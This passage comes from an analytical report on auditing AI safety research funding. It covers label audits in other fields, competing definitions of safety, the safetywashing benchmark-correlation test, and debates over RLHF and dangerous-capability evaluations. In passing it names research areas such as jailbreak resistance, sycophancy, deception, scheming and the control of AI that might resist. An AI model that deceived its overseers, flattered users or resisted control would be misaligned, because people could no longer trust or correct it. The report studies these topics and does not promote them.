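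For projects with mixed aims, NIH adopted a scale that set how much of the cost could come from AIDS funds. A project less than 10% about AIDS would get nothing from those funds, one between 26% and 50% would get half its cost, and one above 75% would get all of it. The nanotechnology agencies had handled mixed projects inconsistently. NIH's scale addressed that problem, but it usually rounds up, so a project that is 30% about AIDS could charge half its cost to the AIDS budget.

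The reviewers rated 242 of 832 outside grants as low priority. *Science* reported this as about 20%, but it is 29%. These grants received $65 million, or 16% of the money under review, so the low-priority share was much higher by number than by value. Among research projects in NIH's own laboratories, 26 of 56 were low priority.

The $65 million went into a common pool for AIDS research, which institutes could compete for under the new priorities. Researchers with low-priority grants could still seek renewal from NIH's other funds, where competition might be stiffer. NIH also dropped the 10% rule, although a 1993 law still required it to keep a separate AIDS budget. Science reported that the total moved could exceed $400 million over several years if later reviews found the same proportion. Mark Harrington of the Treatment Action Group generally supported the change but worried about losing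 research on infections that occur alongside HIV, such as tuberculosis.

Calling all 242 grants mislabeled would be unfair, because NIH had awarded them before it announced the priorities they failed to meet. For example, the Levine report had asked for more research on the human immune system, but the 2015 guidelines ranked immunology research low unless it was specific to HIV. A scientist could have followed the report and still failed the later review. Some investigators did not know that their grants came from AIDS funds.

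### Aid for climate change

Donor governments label their own climate aid using the "Rio markers". The Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor countries within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), introduced these markers in 1998. A donor gives a project 2 if climate change is its principal objective, 1 if it is an important but secondary one, and 0 if the project does not target climate change. The original climate marker covered only mitigation, which means reducing greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. A marker for adaptation, which means coping with a changed climate, followed in 2010.

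*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) checked these grades in a database of 636,962 aid projects from 21 donor countries between 1995 and 2008. Donors had marked 10,414 of the projects as climate-related, including projects on tobacco control and earthquake safety and a Belgian "Love movie festival".

Axel and Katharina Michaelowa of the University of Zurich searched by keyword and found more than 30,000 candidate projects for mitigation and more than 50,000 for adaptation. They checked these by hand and rejected the vast majority, because the keywords had appeared in unrelated contexts. Finally, they reviewed 8,854 projects that donors had marked but the researchers' list had missed. If a description had too little detail to judge, they recorded the project as unclear and did not count it against the donor.

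Of the marked projects, 4,321 (41%) were clearly about climate change, 3,226 (31%) were clearly not, and 2,867 (28%) were unclear. The mislabeled share could be from 31% to 59%, depending on how many of the unclear projects were about climate change. This range is lenient because it counts adaptation projects as correctly labeled, though the marker was meant for mitigation. Only 2,798 of the marked projects were identifiably about mitigation. The other 73% either failed the marker's official definition or had descriptions too vague to show that they met it.

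Donors also left the marker off many projects that qualified for it. The Michaelowas found 3,254 mitigation projects without the marker, more than they found with it. Removing the wrongly marked projects from the donors' list would therefore have corrected only part of the error.

Their comparison of countries can mislead because the denominator covered different kinds of projects for different donors. They divided each donor's wrongly marked projects by all the projects it had graded, including those graded 0. Japan had graded 24,701 projects and had an error rate of 0.09%. The United States never recorded a 0, so its rate of 46% covered only projects it had marked as climate-related. American coding was still plainly poor, since nearly every US wildlife protection project had the marker.

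Some of the errors were probably honest. Officials coded quickly, few were experts on climate policy, and the OECD's instructions at one point had "adaptation" where they should have had "mitigation". But politics seems to have mattered too. The journal version, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011), reports that the ideology of donor governments and the environmental preferences of their voters systematically influenced the coding. That pattern is hard to explain by carelessness alone, though it does not show which officials exaggerated or whether they knew it. Germanwatch, a German environmental organization, examined projects with the newer adaptation marker and listed political motives, haste and unclear definitions among the likely causes.

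Other researchers have since trained software to sort climate aid. In the largest recent recoding, *Are international climate aid really climate-related*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) combined automated text analysis with checks by hand. They examined 63,195 projects that donors had marked as climate-related between 2002 and 2018, and judged 48.6% unrelated to climate change. The rates for the separate markers were higher, at 64.3% for mitigation and 67.8% for adaptation, presumably because some projects did concern climate change but had the wrong marker. They found support for an electoral motive only among less wealthy donor countries.

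### Comparing the audits

| Audit | Who applied the label | Who checked it | Unit counted | Strictness of the definition | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology risk, 2006 | Five US agencies | GAO | 119 projects | Moderate: risk is the primary purpose | 18% failed |
| Nanotechnology risk, 2010 | Seven US agencies | GAO | 236 projects | Moderate: risk is clearly the primary purpose | 18% unclear |
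| Nanotechnology risk, the NNI's 2008 list | The NNI | Maynard | 246 projects | Strict: explicit focus on risk | 75% below the top grade |
| AIDS research, 2015 | NIH institutes | NIH staff | 832 outside grants | Lenient: HIV is a meaningful component | 29% low priority (16% by money) |
| Climate aid, 1995–2008 | Donor governments | Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 marked projects | Lenient: mitigation or adaptation | 31% failed, 28% unclear |
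| Climate aid, 2002–2018 | Donor governments | Bayramoglu and colleagues | 63,195 marked projects | Lenient: any relation to climate change | 49% failed |

Neither these rates nor their average can serve as an estimate for AI safety. In every case officials had applied the label, often to work they were already funding. An engineer developing a water filter gained nothing when NSF reported the project as risk research. Applicants for AI safety money often write the label themselves and may win a grant because of it, so the audits are poor evidence of how often researchers relabel their work. The rate in AI safety could be higher because applicants have a stronger incentive, or lower where specialist funders select each project for its effect on risk.

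The two kinds of work were also easier to tell apart in most of these fields. A reader can usually tell from the abstract whether a study is about nanoparticles harming fish or cleaning water. In AI, a single experiment on making a model follow instructions may both reduce risk and improve the product. The nanotechnology-based drugs are a closer comparison, but GAO left those cases unresolved.

Auditors also tend to examine budgets that people already distrust. The Wilson Center had questioned the government's nanotechnology figures before GAO began, and members of Congress had asked why AIDS received so much more money than other deserving areas, such as heart disease. Budgets that nobody doubted may have had lower error rates, but nobody has measured them. GAO could also get project lists and funding amounts from the agencies and question the officials responsible. Outsiders can do that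 with an AI company's safety research only if the company agrees.

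## Which research counts as safety research?

GAO and Maynard reached different figures for nanotechnology risk research partly because they applied different tests for what counted. An audit of AI safety funding faces the same problem, because AI safety has several competing definitions and no official one. The definition can change the result much more than the choice of reviewers. In the best direct comparison, one team counted 1,882 papers as safety research, and another counted only about 514 of them.

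### Three working definitions

For its public database of AI research, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines safety research as research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. This covers robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, alignment with human values, and monitoring and control. It also covers unwanted bias, because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that designers do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates by race has failed at its intended function, as has a self-driving car that kills someone.

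ETO calls its definition "broad by design", but it excludes a good deal. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper is not enough. A training method that makes AI more accurate in general doesn't qualify, even though accuracy helps reliability. The definition also excludes most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention.

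Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, wrote an agenda for researchers in machine learning (ML). They define ML safety as research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare but extreme events. The agenda has four parts:

- **Robustness:** building models that withstand attacks and extreme events.
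- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse, making models honest about what they know, and finding hidden functions.
- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning to reduce surrounding dangers, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by political leaders in a crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they strongly support research on fairness, privacy and AI policy, but treat these as related fields outside ML safety.

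Silva and Oduro count conference papers using a narrow definition of safety, which centers on misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers or users did not want), misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. They put each paper into exactly one of four classes (safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning), so a paper on both safety and ethics has to count as one or the other. They chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety frameworks, and because they did not want ordinary gains in reliability to count as safety. They do not endorse it, and much of their paper argues that it wrongly excludes racism and other harms that AI already causes.

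Some research meets a narrower definition but not the broad one. ETO excludes AI that detects intruders in computer networks, while Hendrycks and colleagues include it under systemic safety. ETO also excludes research agendas, so it would not count *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* itself as safety research. An auditor who has rejected a project under ETO's definition still has to check it against the others.

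### The same papers under two definitions

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one keyword from a list for each field. They asked a language model whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics. They described AI safety in the prompt as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, which is close to the ML safety agenda.

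In an appendix, Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own corpus and compared the labels:

| Roytburg and Miller's class | Papers | Safety (Silva and Oduro) | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

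If a funder reported the 1,882 papers in the first row as its safety portfolio, 73% of them would be mislabeled under the narrow definition. Counting reliability research as safety research would lower the figure to 42%, and counting ethics research as well would lower it to 32%. None of these figures estimates real mislabeling, because the safety label came from Roytburg and Miller, not from the researchers or their funders.

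The two teams also used different software and procedures, which could account for some of the gap. But those differences applied equally to the ethics papers, on which the teams agreed 81% of the time. So most of the disagreement about safety probably comes from the definitions.

Tests with a fixed definition support this. Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different family, classify a sample of papers using the same instructions. If its results are scaled up to the whole corpus, it would have kept 12.5% of papers as safety or ethics, compared with 12.1% for the first model. Cohen's kappa for the four classes was 0.85, which is high. Roytburg and Miller had two people check 120 of their language model's decisions, and the two agreed on 111. They report a kappa of 0.925, but that is 111 divided by 120, so the figure appears to be simple agreement, and the true kappa would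 be lower.

In close cases, the classification depends more on who reads the paper. When Silva and Oduro's two models judged whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.46. The 27.3% in the table is probably too high, because it comes from a first screening in which the model kept a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. A closer reading later removed 31% of the papers that had passed the screening as safety.

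### Disagreements about values and about words

The roughly 583 papers that moved from safety to reliability mostly reflect a disagreement about what matters. One of them might describe how to train a medical imaging model to report how uncertain it is. As with NSF's research on robots and power grids, whether that counts as AI safety depends partly on whether the reader expects the method to work on much more capable systems. The roughly 181 papers that moved to ethics raise a similar question about which harms count.

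The roughly 604 papers that moved to general machine learning are a different case, which Silva and Oduro attribute to safety vocabulary used in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. Software that learns from recorded data tends to overrate actions that the data barely cover. A conservative algorithm corrects for this by giving those actions low ratings. This usually improves performance, and it can be useful even in a video game where nobody could get hurt. But the same algorithm might stop the controller in Jin's power-grid project from trying something dangerous, so an auditor has to check what the caution is for.

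Roytburg and Miller's keywords made this kind of confusion likely, because their safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "human feedback". In a trial on papers they had labeled by hand, the safety keywords had a false positive rate of 41%. They used a language model to remove false matches, which cut the collection from 11,831 papers to 6,442, but Silva and Oduro's comparison suggests that many false matches remained.

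Some of the 604 papers may still involve a real disagreement. A paper on training chatbots with human feedback could make them both less harmful and more useful, so a reader might reasonably file it under either heading. Silva and Oduro do not say how many papers are like this. The distinction matters to an auditor because a more careful reading should settle a dispute about words, but careful readers with different values will keep disagreeing.

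### Five borderline projects

Written rules are easier to compare when applied to particular projects. In the table below, "probably" means the rules do not settle the case.

| Project | ETO | Hendrycks and colleagues | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an image classifier resist doctored pictures | Yes | Yes | No, reliability |
| Work out what the parts of a language model compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
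| Make a chatbot invent fewer facts | Probably | Yes | Probably not, reliability |
| Reduce racial bias in a lending program | Yes | No, related field | No, ethics |
| Train a warehouse robot to avoid hitting people | Yes | Probably | Probably not, reliability or general machine learning |

If the five projects had equal budgets, safety research would make up 100% of this portfolio under ETO's definition, 80% under the ML safety agenda and 20% under the narrow definition. These percentages would usually differ less in a real portfolio, because it would also contain projects that all three definitions classify the same way.

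**Image classifiers.** An attacker can make a classifier misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. ETO lists this problem among its included topics, and Hendrycks and colleagues devote a section to it. They also urge researchers to study other kinds of attack, since malicious software doesn't have to look almost identical to harmless software to get past a detector. Silva and Oduro classify attacks on specialized vision models as reliability research but attacks on language models and AI agents as safety research, so a research group could move from one class to the other by changing the model it attacks.

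All three definitions include interpretability research, which looks inside a model to find out how it works. ETO lists explainability. Hendrycks and colleagues want tools that find hidden functions, including ones that predict what a model can do from its internal numbers alone. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even in toy models. They put explanations meant for the people a system affects, such as a rejected loan applicant, under ethics. Interpretability makes up 761 of the 2,182 papers in their final safety class, so excluding it would shrink the class by more than a third.

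Chatbots sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues count tools that detect hallucination as safety research, along with training that discourages falsehoods, because people cannot supervise a model that misrepresents what it knows. ETO would probably accept a project aimed at preventing such errors in use, but it would probably reject one that only trained a more knowledgeable model and reported higher scores, since it excludes general gains in accuracy. Silva and Oduro put truthfulness in deployed models under reliability but have a separate safety category for deception, so a project on chatbots that knowingly mislead their users would be more likely to count.

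**Fairness.** ETO counts efforts to remove bias from a lending program as safety research, but not a philosophical paper on what a fair lending decision would be. Hendrycks and colleagues assign fairness to a neighboring field, but their alignment section lists it among the values that AI systems should learn. Silva and Oduro classify work on bias in language models as ethics unless it studies bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, for example by testing their safeguards.

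A learned controller that keeps a robot from hitting people fits ETO's definition well. It probably also fits the ML safety agenda, which includes building systems that obey constraints and act cautiously. Silva and Oduro have no rule for robots, but a warehouse robot hardly counts as a highly capable system in their sense.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers, partly by gathering publications from 35 organizations and other researchers known for safety work. They excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, so they would presumably have excluded Jin's project. Searching safety organizations is a practical way to find safety papers, but it is less suitable for an audit, because an auditor who assumes that everything a safety organization publishes is safety research will never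 find that organization's mislabeled work.

### Should present harms count?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. That would include work on bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism and rogue AI. They recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders consider research that never mentions catastrophe.

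One argument is that most technical safety research applies to both small and large harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained similar text, so researchers who learn how to prevent one may well learn how to prevent the other. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems, such as AI-generated misinformation undermining democracy as a whole rather than a single election.

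Two teams could run nearly the same experiments on a current model, and only one might add a paragraph saying the results will help control future systems. Under a definition of safety research based on future catastrophes, only that team is doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, since the people who add such a paragraph will mostly be those who already accept that definition. The definition also makes relabeling easy, since anyone can add the paragraph without changing the experiments.

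A broad definition of safety research might lead the field to neglect the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would only lose its automatic priority, and that funders should still prefer it if it reduces harm more effectively than other research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not. Their reply works for a funder that is free to reduce any harm from AI, but not for a donor who gave money specifically to prevent a catastrophe and wants to know whether the money went toward that.

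Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition on different grounds, arguing that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Of the 2,182 papers in their safety class, only 8 mention race and none name Black communities. They concede that this is partly a result of their own sorting rules, which classify most research on bias as ethics. But some of their examples are hard to dismiss, such as several papers which found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Developers build such filters to make AI safer, yet this research was framed and published as ethics.

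Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research on who should hold power over AI, on justice for people it has already harmed, and on using it to help people flourish. They consider this work valuable but exclude it because its main aim is not to reduce harm.

The case for a narrow definition rests partly on how bad the worst outcomes could be. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues will "cease to even matter" if humanity goes extinct. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could support research on lending bias and still want it counted separately from research on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy filed its contribution to the NSF program under risks from advanced AI, so a figure for safety content that included work on fairness or warehouse robots would not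 show whether the money had gone toward reducing those risks.

Another reason to define safety research strictly is that some of the work might be funded anyway. Companies already have commercial reasons to make chatbots more accurate and robots less likely to hit people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave adversarial robustness their lowest rating for neglectedness in 2021 because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, so a donor who pays for more of it may add little. However, this argument is about where money does the most good, and a project can be safety research even if someone else would have paid for it.

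The narrow definition is also less strict than it sounds. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers are about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons, or controlling AI systems that might resist. Much of the rest is interpretability, training methods, and attacks on language models, which could help with many risks, large or small. A donor who cares only about loss of control might need a fourth, stricter definition.

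### Reporting a range

Measurement cannot show whether research on racial bias in lending belongs in AI safety, because the answer depends on the definition. An auditor who picks one definition and reports one number decides this without telling the reader. An audit should report the share of work that counts as safety research under each of several stated definitions, beginning with the funder's own if it has published one. For the 1,882 papers above, the shares would be 27% under the narrow definition, 58% with reliability added and 68% with ethics added as well.

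The range should reflect only disagreements about what to include. If a project on video games is in the portfolio because its abstract contains the word "conservative", the auditor should correct the error before calculating anything. Disagreement between readers who use the same definition belongs in a margin of error around each figure.

A reader needs to read each project only once, recording what kind of system it studies, what harm it addresses and whether reducing that harm is the main aim. Anyone can then apply a different definition to the same records, as with Maynard's grades for nanotechnology projects. If the results still vary widely between definitions, as they did for the five borderline projects, the funder's use of "AI safety" is too vague for an outsider to check.

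## Can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

Many projects can fairly be called both safety and capabilities research, whichever definition an auditor picks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a quantitative test for separating the two, which checks whether generally more capable models also score higher on benchmarks meant to measure safety. The test can expose a misleading benchmark, but it can't classify a project. It also doesn't settle two long-running arguments about dual-use research, over training AI on human feedback and over testing AI for dangerous abilities.

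### How the test works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

Next they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If B is the rescaled matrix and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot, it accounted for 78.3%.

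Finally, for each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by benchmark score, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Where necessary, they flipped a benchmark's scale so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows the arithmetic:

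| Model | Math | Reading | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 45 | −2.8 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 41 | 60 | −0.9 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 59 | 65 | 1.4 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 63 | 75 | 2.8 | 70 | 40 |

The math scores average 50, the reading scores average 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Model A is 13 points below average in math and 15 below in reading, so its rescaled scores are −1.3 and −1.5. With only two benchmarks that rise together, the first component weights them equally, and adding them gives −2.8. (The exact formula also divides by √2, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

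Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. On the truthfulness quiz, only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A company could probably raise a model's quiz score just by making the model more capable, but that would not reliably make it harder to jailbreak. Five models are too few for a real study, because a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time.

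### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues found high correlations for about half of the safety benchmarks they tested. They counted anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
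| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
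| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The question-answering benchmarks QuALITY and GPQA can be listed as safety benchmarks because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues argued that many methods developed in these experiments are repackaged techniques for answering questions better.

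The way researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Two measures of calibration gave very different results in chat models: root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 because it combines calibration with accuracy. If one model is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always claims 90%, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration when only its model's accuracy had improved.

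Negative correlations with capability need more careful interpretation. A more capable model usually knows more biology, including the dangerous parts, so a developer can't raise a model's WMDP score just by making it more capable. Ren and colleagues therefore considered the benchmark a poor tool for safetywashing. But a correlation of −0.88 also means that the benchmark mostly measures capability in reverse, so a developer could score well by building a worse model. A funder would have to check that a project removed the dangerous knowledge and left the rest intact.

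### Later checks

All of these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and even the strongest of those were far weaker than today's. Later studies support the first step of the method. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance among a recent set of leading models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks, but warns that comparing models released years apart raises such figures. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which could have raised their figures in a similar way.

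Researchers disagree about whether one capabilities score is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* recounts that different teams have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending partly on which models and benchmarks they included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second component that seems to reflect being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps math. A safety benchmark that mainly tracked a second ability like this could have a low correlation with the first component and still measure capability.

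The closest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

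Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format affects its correlations. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Most of the benchmarks with high correlations in the 2024 table are multiple-choice tests, as many capability benchmarks are, while jailbreak tests need open-ended replies, so format could explain some of the difference between them. It can't explain all of it, since MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations and still had a correlation of 0.79.

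Small samples are another problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In R-Judge, one of its benchmarks, a model judges whether a recorded series of actions was unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at 0.85 with its score on a general knowledge test in the first nine models, but at only 0.16 in twenty. R-Judge's official score, which gives no direct credit for clearing harmless records, correlated at 0.76 with the same knowledge test. A researcher could therefore make R-Judge look like a capability test or a distinct safety test by choosing which number to report.

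Tests of what models tend to do may be easier to separate from capability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard. Ren and colleagues had noticed the same contrast between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and the behavioral tests, but they warned against assuming it always holds.

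### Why the test can't classify projects

Suppose two teams each raise a TruthfulQA score from 40 to 55. The first trains a larger model. The second keeps the same model and gets it to state what it already knows, without changing its math or reading scores. Only the second team has done something specific to truthfulness, but the benchmark's correlation with capability is 0.81 in both cases. That correlation is calculated across models, so it can't show what either project caused.

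An auditor could learn more by comparing the same model with and without a project's method, on both safety and capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues were skeptical of relying on such controls, because researchers have gradually abandoned them before and face pressure to do so again when a benchmark becomes popular. Their concern is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but an auditor can still require the comparison for a finished project.

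Many projects have no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and the detection of hidden functions because these areas lacked established benchmarks. Interpretability makes up more than a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, so the test would miss much of a typical portfolio.

A property can also improve with capability and still matter for safety. A medical chatbot that invents fewer drug interactions is less dangerous, even if the improvement came from a larger model. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to ordinary progress and work on those that will persist. This is sensible if progress comes soon enough, but patients could be harmed in the meantime. Their argument also concerns whether the work achieves something that would not have happened anyway, rather than whether it is safety research.

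Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to grantmakers. They offer this as one of three explanations for safetywashing and don't estimate how often it happens. Their correlations can't be used to estimate it, since an applicant's choice of a good or bad benchmark doesn't show whether the applicant was sincere.

### Training on human feedback

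Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that became ordinary product development. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. Most plausible plans for aligning AI have people evaluate a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they approve of. In 2017 many researchers thought this was impractical because human judgments were too expensive. Christiano argued that it was hard to study how the approach fails before anyone had built it, and that more ambitious methods use the same components. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a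 human judge.

Christiano also thought the harm was small, because other developers would probably have adopted RLHF or something similar, and because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that this work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought avoiding RLHF might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would then have arrived more abruptly.

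One critic commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had been like an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. The critic doubted that others would have done the same work, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT spread quickly partly because it was easy to use and the public had not realized how good language models were.

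Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano found an extra $10 billion plausible once the critic explained that total AI investment was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, and the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Neither had much data to go on. The critic later pointed to the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to show what happened without RLHF, but outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

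The critic is probably right that RLHF had more commercial value than its early defenders expected. That doesn't make the 2017 project mislabeled, because its stated aim was to make later safety research possible. But the safety label on RLHF work is much less informative now. In a keyword count, preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard way to train products. The human preference benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested mostly rewarded general capability, which fits this change.

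Christiano doesn't think RLHF research is automatically alignment research either, and wants researchers to explain which important failure each project addresses. They might, for example, train models to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them, or study cases in which a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. An auditor could apply the same test to any RLHF grant. A proposal whose only stated goal is more helpful answers would fail, even if it called the work "alignment".

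### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Evaluations raise a similar problem. Some test whether a model behaves safely, but capability evaluations measure what it can do, such as find security flaws or carry out AI research. Governments and companies can use the results to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. Developers can also use the results to find weaknesses in their models and train the models to do better.

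Open Philanthropy ran into this problem in 2023, when it invited proposals for new benchmarks of AI agents. It argued that almost no existing benchmark measured progress toward extreme capabilities, such as greatly speeding up research and development. Its calls for proposals excluded projects to build more capable agents, but Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, acknowledged in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) that better benchmarks could also help developers improve their models. Cotra thought the benefits were larger, and asked 47 experienced people working to reduce extreme risks from AI whether they agreed. Of the 30 who replied, 25 answered favorably. The survey is reassuring about Open Philanthropy's motives, but it shows only what people in the field expected. In a later call, Open Philanthropy said it urgently needed harder tests because models had already mastered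 some of the existing ones.

In the online post *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea*, Charlie Steiner questioned whether such benchmarks help safety. Steiner saw value in tests for bioweapons knowledge, because a company that uses them to improve its product will try to make the product less dangerous. Tests of programming and machine-learning research seemed different to Steiner, since a company would want a higher score. Some commenters replied that laws need measurable thresholds, that results could persuade people who dismiss AI as a fad, and that developers already have many internal benchmarks. Another commenter noted that a benchmark that persuades doubters could also persuade them to invest.

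*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an advisor to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, goes further. It argues that evaluations help only if the law restricts dangerous systems, and that they draw effort away from passing such laws. It also objects that outside testers take on the job of proving that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Testers depend on companies for access to models, so in effect they test for the companies for free, using charitable and public money. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* adds that alarming results can serve as advertising, because a model that could help a hacker must be good at programming.

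One commenter replied that the essay was wrong about the law, citing the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and said evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. Another argued that lawmakers can regulate more easily if capable testers already exist. These replies are stronger against the claim that evaluations are useless without laws than against the worry about testers' independence, because a tester that fears losing access has a reason to soften its public criticism whatever the law says.

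When auditing an evaluation, its intended use is more informative than its subject. There is a strong case for classifying a test of AI research skills as safety research if a government or company has agreed to act on the result, or if the testers keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The case is weaker if the testers only publish a leaderboard. Two grants for nearly identical tests could therefore deserve different classifications for reasons that their titles would not show.

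### Counting dual-use research

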